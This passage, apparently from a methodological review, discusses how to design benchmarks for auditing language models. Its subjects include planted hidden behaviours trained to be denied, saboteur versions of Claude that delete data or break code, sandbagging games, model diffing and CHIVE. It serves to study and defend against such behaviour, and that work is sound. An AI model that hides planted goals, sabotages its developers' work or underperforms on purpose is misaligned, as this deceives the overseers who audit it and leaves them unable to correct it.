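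An agent that has not seen the list can still guess behaviours from general knowledge. None of the configurations measured how far guessing could go, because the agent could always chat with the model, but the results for single behaviours give a rough idea. The agent evidently does not often guess scepticism about AI regulation, since it found this in only one of 16 runs even with chat. Many people, however, would include flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment in a list of ten ways a chatbot might misbehave, and the agent reliably found all three with ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to how often the models display these behaviours, which is plausible, but running the same agent without access to the model would show how much of the success came from guessing.

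Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this in its instructions. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often the agent would report a behaviour in an ordinary model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) provides some evidence from a stricter test. The auditor read up to 50 answers from a model, then either described a single hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. It had no list of candidates, and its training data was older than AuditBench.

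When a system prompt forbade the models to deny having a goal, the auditor described the planted behaviour exactly in 62% of trials on 14 of the document-trained models. But with the same prompt, it correctly concluded that unmodified Llama had no hidden behaviour in only 8% of trials, compared with 49% and 53% with two less insistent prompts. When the auditor wrongly reported a hidden behaviour, it was usually a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which Llama had made up under pressure.

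Invented behaviours can also match the answer key. Prasanna and colleagues trained a control model on answers from a model with nothing planted. Under the insistent prompt, up to 16.5% of the control's answers matched the description of emotional attachment, and the same share matched self-promotion. No more than 1.5% matched any of the other 12 behaviours. An audit could therefore earn some credit for finding emotional attachment or self-promotion even if the planting had failed.

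The behaviours may not have been planted equally well in every model. AuditBench also has versions based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of these before using them. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to display its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Flattery and self-promotion were among the behaviours that failed the check, perhaps because unmodified Qwen already does some of both. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions. In the developers' own tests, each of these displayed its behaviour more, on average, than ordinary Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement than the one Kane and colleagues set.

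The developers also tuned several white-box tools on 12 of the benchmark's models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. They used these models to choose settings such as how strongly to steer and which autoencoder features to discard. The headline averages include those six behaviours. The other eight are a fairer test, and readers can work out their averages from the paper's results for each behaviour. If the tuning inflated any scores, it most likely favoured the white-box tools, so it is unlikely to explain why they scored lower than the black-box ones.

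### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to avoid detection. The test also included two benign models. One had internal company knowledge and was the starting point for all the others, and the second was trained further on documents about how Claude should behave.

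Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of the five models, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but Petri lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. Many transcripts, including those from the benign models, showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

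The choice of benign models made the test usefully harder, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. If the released model had been the only comparison, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average misbehaviour, but so would the benign models.

Two benign models are still far too few to measure false alarms. If an auditor wrongly flags a share f of benign models, the chance of clearing both is (1 − f)². An auditor who flags half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time. Clearing both is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any false-alarm rate up to 78%, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. To bring that limit below 10%, an auditor would have to clear 29 benign models without a mistake. By the same reasoning, with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%.

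Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, since the researcher found clear examples of sabotage by every saboteur. But these models did little to conceal their sabotage. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

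### Comparing a planted model with the original

Researchers use the name *model diffing* for any method that, like the Activation Difference Lens, compares a fine-tuned model with its original. One method from 2026 works directly on the weights. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the original from the fine-tuned version and writes the difference as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

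Each σ gives the size of a part, and u and v are lists of numbers that give its direction. The method keeps only the largest part and adds it back to the original weights. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post introducing the method, this can preserve the planted behaviour while undoing the model's training not to admit it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested the method on AuditBench. The method did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models, but little better than the baseline on transcript-trained ones. A second method, which amplifies the differences between two models' scores for possible next tokens, performed about as well. It could also use a model with a safety prompt for comparison instead of the original model.

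The success on document-trained models may depend on how AuditBench was built. Its developers first planted each behaviour and then trained the model not to admit to it, which could make the two changes easier to separate. If a model learned to misbehave and to hide it at the same time, the largest part of the difference might contain both changes.

Kane and colleagues instead fine-tune a small share of the weights in both the audited model and the original on examples of a suspected behaviour, and test whether the audited model picks it up more readily. All seven of the AuditBench models that had passed their check did so, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. However, these models had the clearest behaviours, and the auditor must already suspect roughly the right behaviour.

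Model diffing may not need access to activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that a language model describing the differences between two models performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. AuditBench used the language-model approach, along with a white-box comparison, to check three of its retrained models for side effects. The models sometimes invented facts or went off topic, which AuditBench describes as normal after narrow fine-tuning.

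## Rules for a planted test, with a worked design

Each shortcut that inflated link-prediction scores has a counterpart in tests of interpretability tools:

| Shortcut | With withheld links | With planted or published answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant encodings | The training data contains the withheld fact backwards or under another name | The model reveals the answer when asked, or the examples given to an agent do |
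| Frequency | A method does well by favouring popular entities | A method does well by finding common features or choosing the most common label |
| Easy alternatives | Most wrong candidates are the wrong type of entity | Components outside the circuit have no effect on the answer |
| Scoring quirks | The scoring program puts the right answer first among ties | An agent may make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones |
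| Prior knowledge | A model saw the test facts in pretraining | An agent remembers the published circuit |
| Traces of construction | The way testers cut up a graph leaves right answers closer than wrong ones | Fine-tuning on one subject leaves related words in the activations |

Planted tests differ most from knowledge-graph tests in the traces they can leave. Knowledge-graph testers removed links from data that other people had compiled for their own purposes, so every withheld link is a recorded fact. An answer planted in a model can leave marks, and it may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. The marks are also hard to remove without damaging the answer. When Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the training data to hide a planted belief, the belief became weaker.

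FB15k has 59,071 test triples, while AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviours, and adding a model takes another training run. Chance therefore affects results much more in planted tests.

### Baselines, separate scores and matched candidates

Testers should run shortcut baselines before they publish a benchmark. Researchers had been using FB15k for four years when Dettmers and colleagues showed that a single rule could rank the right answer first for 65.8% of its queries.

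*Pando* included baselines from the start. It consists of 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that depends on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicts the model's other decisions. On models not trained to explain themselves, a baseline agent that saw only the ten decisions was right 75.0% of the time. Two tools based on gradients raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%, but agents with the other four tools scored between 73.3% and 74.9%.

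A program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them scored 77.1% without a language model or any tool. It relied on the fact that the hidden rules were decision trees, which nobody would know about a natural model.

Baselines take little effort, but they test only for shortcuts someone has thought of. Akrami and colleagues showed this with the rule that scored 51.6% on YAGO3-10.

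Results also need to be reported separately for the items that a shortcut solves. On YAGO3-10, Akrami and colleagues found that the embedding model RotatE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.612 on the two relations that largely duplicate each other, but only 0.304 on the rest. An overall average hides this difference. Splitting the results makes each estimate less precise, because each group has fewer items. In a test with 20 planted models, a group may contain only five or six.

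False candidates should match the true ones in every respect that a shortcut could use. When the wrong candidates were random, Ott and colleagues' baseline scored 93.8% just by recognising entity types. In a circuit test, this means including decoys, like the four among Khan and colleagues' ten components. But a candidate meant to be false is more likely to turn out true if it closely resembles a true one, so testers have to check each one.

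### Control models and checks on the planting

Testers should include control models. TrojAI's test teams did this by leaving roughly half of their 19,264 models clean. Reese and colleagues still describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category looks much like one with a trojan.

If the control is a developer's released model with no further fine-tuning, a tool can pick out the planted models by any sign of fine-tuning. A better control is fine-tuned by the same amount, on the same subject and in the same format, but without the planted behaviour. This roughly doubles the amount of fine-tuning needed to build a benchmark.

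Szablewski and colleagues used a check that takes less work. They scored each model's readings for quirks planted in other models, for instance by looking for words about submarines in the readings of a model that prefers Italian food. Any score on such a mismatch is noise, and many of their logit-lens results were no better than that noise.

Benchmarks should use several planting methods, because the method can matter more than the tool. Szablewski and colleagues trained models on the answers of a teacher model that had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 28.9% of the time when the teacher had learned it from example conversations, but only 5.6% of the time when the teacher had learned it from pairs of better and worse answers. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked. A tester with a limited budget should therefore try different methods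 before repeating the same one, but each method needs its own tuning to make the behaviour equally strong in all the models.

Testers also have to confirm that a planted behaviour is present and depends on its trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace measure how often the behaviour appears on prompts with the trigger and on matching prompts without it. For example, a model that recommends a low dose to everyone has not learned to treat Asian patients differently. Testers can check whether a planted circuit works by itself by ablating the rest of the network. One of Gupta and colleagues' models was only 63% accurate on this test.

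The training may have changed other things. None of the 11 earlier projects that Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed had fully measured whether its models could still hold an ordinary conversation. They also examined 80 of the *Pando* models, whose average rating for general chat was about 86% of the original model's.

Strict checks eliminate many models. When Kane and colleagues checked whether AuditBench's smaller models showed their planted behaviours, only seven of 13 passed. TrojAI had 28,235 models left over that missed its accuracy requirement or were surplus. Wang, Bau and Wallace warn that developers may optimise for the checks without making the models more realistic.

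### Keeping the answers secret

The people who plant the answers should not develop the tools or grade the results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest that separated these roles. A red team built five models for each game, any of which might deliberately underperform on certain tasks, and a blue team tried to identify the ones that did. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence. Separating the roles takes more people, and tool developers cannot learn from their failures until the game is over.

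Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI kept its test models hidden. A server at NIST, the US standards agency, ran each team's detector on them in an isolated virtual machine with no internet connection. Teams could debug their detectors on a few public models, and a waiting period limited how often they could submit. The organisers did not send out the hidden models because they wanted automatic detectors, and people could have inspected the models by hand. This made debugging slow, because the server checked for new submissions only about every ten minutes and research code had to run without its author there to fix it.

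Sealing is harder with investigator agents. An agent built on a commercial model has to contact that model over the internet, so testers cannot cut the connection completely, and the company that runs the model receives the test material.

A sealed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that gets a score after each submission can gradually tune its detector to the hidden models. TrojAI therefore ran a series of rounds, most of them with new training, test and holdout models. Replacing a test set takes about as much work as making the original, and the new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers also run some older tools on the new set.

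Before seeing any results, testers should settle how many guesses a tool gets, what counts as correct and how to break ties. Sun and colleagues lowered CapsE's score from a reported 0.523 to 0.150 by changing only the rule for ties. To win in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every underperforming model and at 50% or less for every benign one, with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

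Minder and colleagues wrote a separate five-point scale for each kind of planted behaviour. For the cat-loving model, an answer had to name cats to score 5. An answer that named a similar animal, such as a dog, scored 4, but an eagle was too different to score 4.

Testers also need to know how large a difference between two tools' scores must be before it is unlikely to be noise. Chanin computed each score five times on the same autoencoder, using different random seeds. If the standard deviation of the five results is d, two single results must differ by about 3.93 × d to be reliably different at the 95% level. In sparse probing with one latent, d was 0.009, so a difference smaller than about 0.035 could be noise.

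Scoring rules fixed in advance can turn out to be flawed, for example if an agent gives a correct answer in a form nobody expected. Testers can then add a second score and explain why, but they should still report the score they planned.

### Correcting a score for a shortcut

Suppose a tool scores s and a shortcut baseline scores b on the same items. The corrected score is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

This score is the tool's lead over the baseline divided by the largest possible lead. A perfect tool scores 1, a tool that matches the baseline scores 0, and a tool that does worse scores below 0. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement in place of the baseline.

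| Test | Tool or model, s | Baseline, b | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.022 / 0.284 = 0.08 |
| WN18 | 0.946 | 0.964 | −0.018 / 0.036 = −0.5 |
| *Pando*, ten decisions only as baseline | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.047 / 0.250 = 0.19 |
| *Pando*, decision-tree program as baseline | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.026 / 0.229 = 0.11 |

On FB15k, the best embedding model that Akrami and colleagues tested achieved only 8% of the possible improvement over their simple rule. The striking result for WN18 comes from a difference of 1.8 percentage points, because a small change in s changes the corrected score a lot when the baseline is nearly perfect. The two *Pando* rows show that the result also depends on the choice of baseline, so testers should choose the baseline in advance and name it.

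A more serious limit is that the formula uses only totals. Let a be the tool's success rate on the items that the shortcut solves, and r its success rate on the others. Then

s = b × a + (1 − b) × r

and the corrected score works out as

r − b × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

The corrected score equals r only if the tool solves everything the shortcut solves, and is lower otherwise. ConvE, for example, ranked the right answer first for 64.3% of the FB15k triples that had a reversed or duplicate version and 37.3% of those that did not. Its overall score is therefore at most 64.3%, and its corrected score at most −0.26, even though it predicted more than a third of the triples for which the simple rule was little help.

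The alternative is to report r directly by scoring only the items that the shortcut misses. This credits the tool for what it does without the shortcut, and a near-perfect baseline does not distort the result. But it requires results for each item, and few items may be left. Those items may also be unusually hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. If the baseline involves guessing, they will also include some easy items that it guessed wrong. Reporting both scores, with the number of items used to calculate r, avoids relying on either score alone.

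### A worked design

Suppose testers want to know whether a tool that reads activations helps an investigator agent find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned language models. They could build 20 planted models and 20 controls:

1. Write 20 lists of eight possible behaviours. The eight on each list share a subject and are equally specific. A list about food might include recommending Italian dishes, avoiding spicy ones and praising expensive restaurants.
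2. Draw one behaviour from each list by lot and plant it in a model. Use four planting methods for five models each, and adjust the training so that each model shows its behaviour on about 70% of the prompts meant to trigger it.
3. For each planted model, train a control on the same amount of material about the same subject, in the same format, without any of the eight behaviours.
4. Check every model for all eight behaviours on its list.
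5. Give the agent the 40 models in random order, each with its list. It must choose one behaviour or answer "none". Run it five times on each model and use its most frequent answer, counting a tie as "none".

Drawing the behaviour by lot protects against correct guesses based on prior knowledge. If all eight behaviours are equally likely, a method with no evidence from the model will be right one time in eight on average, or 2.5 times in 20. The shared subject protects against correct guesses based on obvious traces of construction, because a tool that detects only "food" cannot tell the eight behaviours apart.

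Step 4 can bias the draw. At the pass rate Kane and colleagues found, testers would have to train about 37 models to get 20 that pass. If behaviours that are hard to plant fail more often, the models that pass are no longer a fair sample, and an agent could score higher by guessing behaviours that are easy to plant. A guessing baseline would help reveal this.

The design has three baselines:

- **Guessing:** the agent's language model sees the lists but not the models, and must always choose a behaviour.
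- **Trace reader:** a program compares each model with its original on unrelated text, lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely, and picks the behaviour closest to them in meaning. It answers "none" if no words stand out.
- **Chat only:** the same agent, with the same budget, can question the model but does not have the tool.

The following results are invented:

| Method | Behaviours found in planted models | 95% interval | Controls wrongly flagged | 95% interval |
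|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3 of 20 | 5–36% | – | – |
| Trace reader | 5 of 20 | 11–47% | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Chat only | 8 of 20 | 22–61% | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| Agent with the tool | 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples. For a proportion p out of n models, with z = 1.96, the limits are

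[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here n is 20, not 100, because five runs on the same model are not five independent tests.

The trace reader flagged 17 of the 20 controls. If the controls had been untouched original models, it would have found no differences to report and might have looked like a good detector.

The intervals for the two agents overlap, but both agents examined the same models, so it is better to compare them model by model. Suppose both found seven of the behaviours, only the agent with the tool found another seven, only the chat agent found one, and neither found the other five. If the tool made no difference, each of the eight disagreements would be equally likely to favour either agent. A split of 7 to 1 or 8 to 0, in either direction, would then occur 18 times in 256, or 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. With twice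 as many models and a split of 14 to 2, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 0.4%.

With chat as the baseline, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.50. The agent with the tool found 7 of the 12 behaviours that the chat agent missed (58%, with an interval of 32% to 81%).

The agent with the tool also has a false-positive rate of 10%, which matters more in practice than in the test, where half the models have a planted behaviour. Suppose one deployed model in 100 has a hidden behaviour. Among 1,000 models, the agent would find seven of the ten real cases and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, so about 93% of its reports would be false. Testers would need many more than 20 controls to measure the rate well, because even a tool that flagged none of the 20 could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 14%.

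Five models per planting method are too few to rank the methods, but enough to show whether nearly all the tool's successes came from one method. The agent should also describe each model's behaviour in its own words before it sees the list of eight options, because a tool may be good enough to pick the behaviour from a list but not to find it unaided.

### Whether such a test resembles real use

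Someone auditing a real model can use all of these shortcuts: asking the model, comparing it with an earlier version, guessing from experience and looking for traces of its training. A test that rules them out could reject a tool that works well in practice.

The objection is right about tests of whole audits, where auditors should be free to use whatever they would normally have. But to find out what one tool contributes, testers need to know what the auditors could have achieved without it. Both tests can use the same models, with an open version that allows every method and a restricted version that removes shortcuts unavailable in the cases people care about. For example, a restricted test meant for companies that audit their customers' fine-tuned models can still allow comparison with the original model.

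Another approach is to vary a shortcut instead of removing it. *Pando* trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully and others to give a false explanation:

| Correct predictions | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best tool | 79.4% | 78.7% |

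Asking for an explanation worked better than any tool when the explanations were true, and slightly worse than having no extra help when they were false. With separate results for the two groups, auditors can judge a tool according to how much they trust the model, which they couldn't do with a single average.

Removing a shortcut can also make the models less natural. To help detectors distinguish trojans from ordinary mistakes, TrojAI's test teams made their models as accurate as they could, and as resistant as was reasonable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. Reese and colleagues report that false positives still persisted. Ordinary models may also be less accurate and less resistant than these test models.

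*Pando* argues, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do, that tools which fail a simplified test are unlikely to succeed on something harder. But a planted model may be harder to interpret than a natural one if its training has damaged it. Wang, Bau and Wallace used a gentler method to retrain 80 of *Pando*'s models to follow the same rules, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and chat ability.

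### CHIVE, a test that needs no planting

Testers can avoid traces of construction by using behaviours that a model already has. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces one way to do this, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do when the prompt changes.

CHIVE has four steps:

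1. Run a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigator agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, run the model again each time, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

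In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

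The answer key consists of the measured effects rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. The false claims are well matched to the true ones because they come from edits that the investigator thought promising enough to try.

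The wide gap between 15 and 50 points keeps most measurement noise out of the answer key. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the measured rates would differ by 50 points or more less than once in 5,000 trials. With ten responses to each, this would happen about 4% of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE with ten responses to produce training data, where some wrong labels may be acceptable. It also had a language model describe each edit without knowing its effect, which is another useful separation of roles.

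To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent a conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. The baseline agent saw nothing else. Other agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved on the baseline. This held for two models under study and for agents built on three families of language model. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

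The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the conversation already. It needed the connection between them, and the natural-language autoencoder's outputs included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same kinds of tool had done better on planted behaviours. To find a planted behaviour, an auditor often only has to notice a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt that doesn't stand out.

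CHIVE has its own limits. Predicting the result of an edit has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The tools may only read activations, since changing them would come close to running the experiment that supplies the answer. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do, because some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit. The behaviours also tend to be simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story.

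In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues compare their test with Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models. Case studies in these reports use similar tools, often to judge what a model believed, such as whether it knew its code was hiding misbehaviour. Such beliefs may be easier to read from activations than the cause of a coding mistake. But most of the case studies do not show what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers cannot tell how much the tools added.

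Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone.

Some questions do not suit CHIVE because no clean edit to the prompt would settle them. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test but never says so, an edit that removes the signs of testing may also change other things that matter. Testers could plant this behavior in a model, so that it behaves well only when it detects a test, but they would have to check that the planting had not left an easier clue to the answer.
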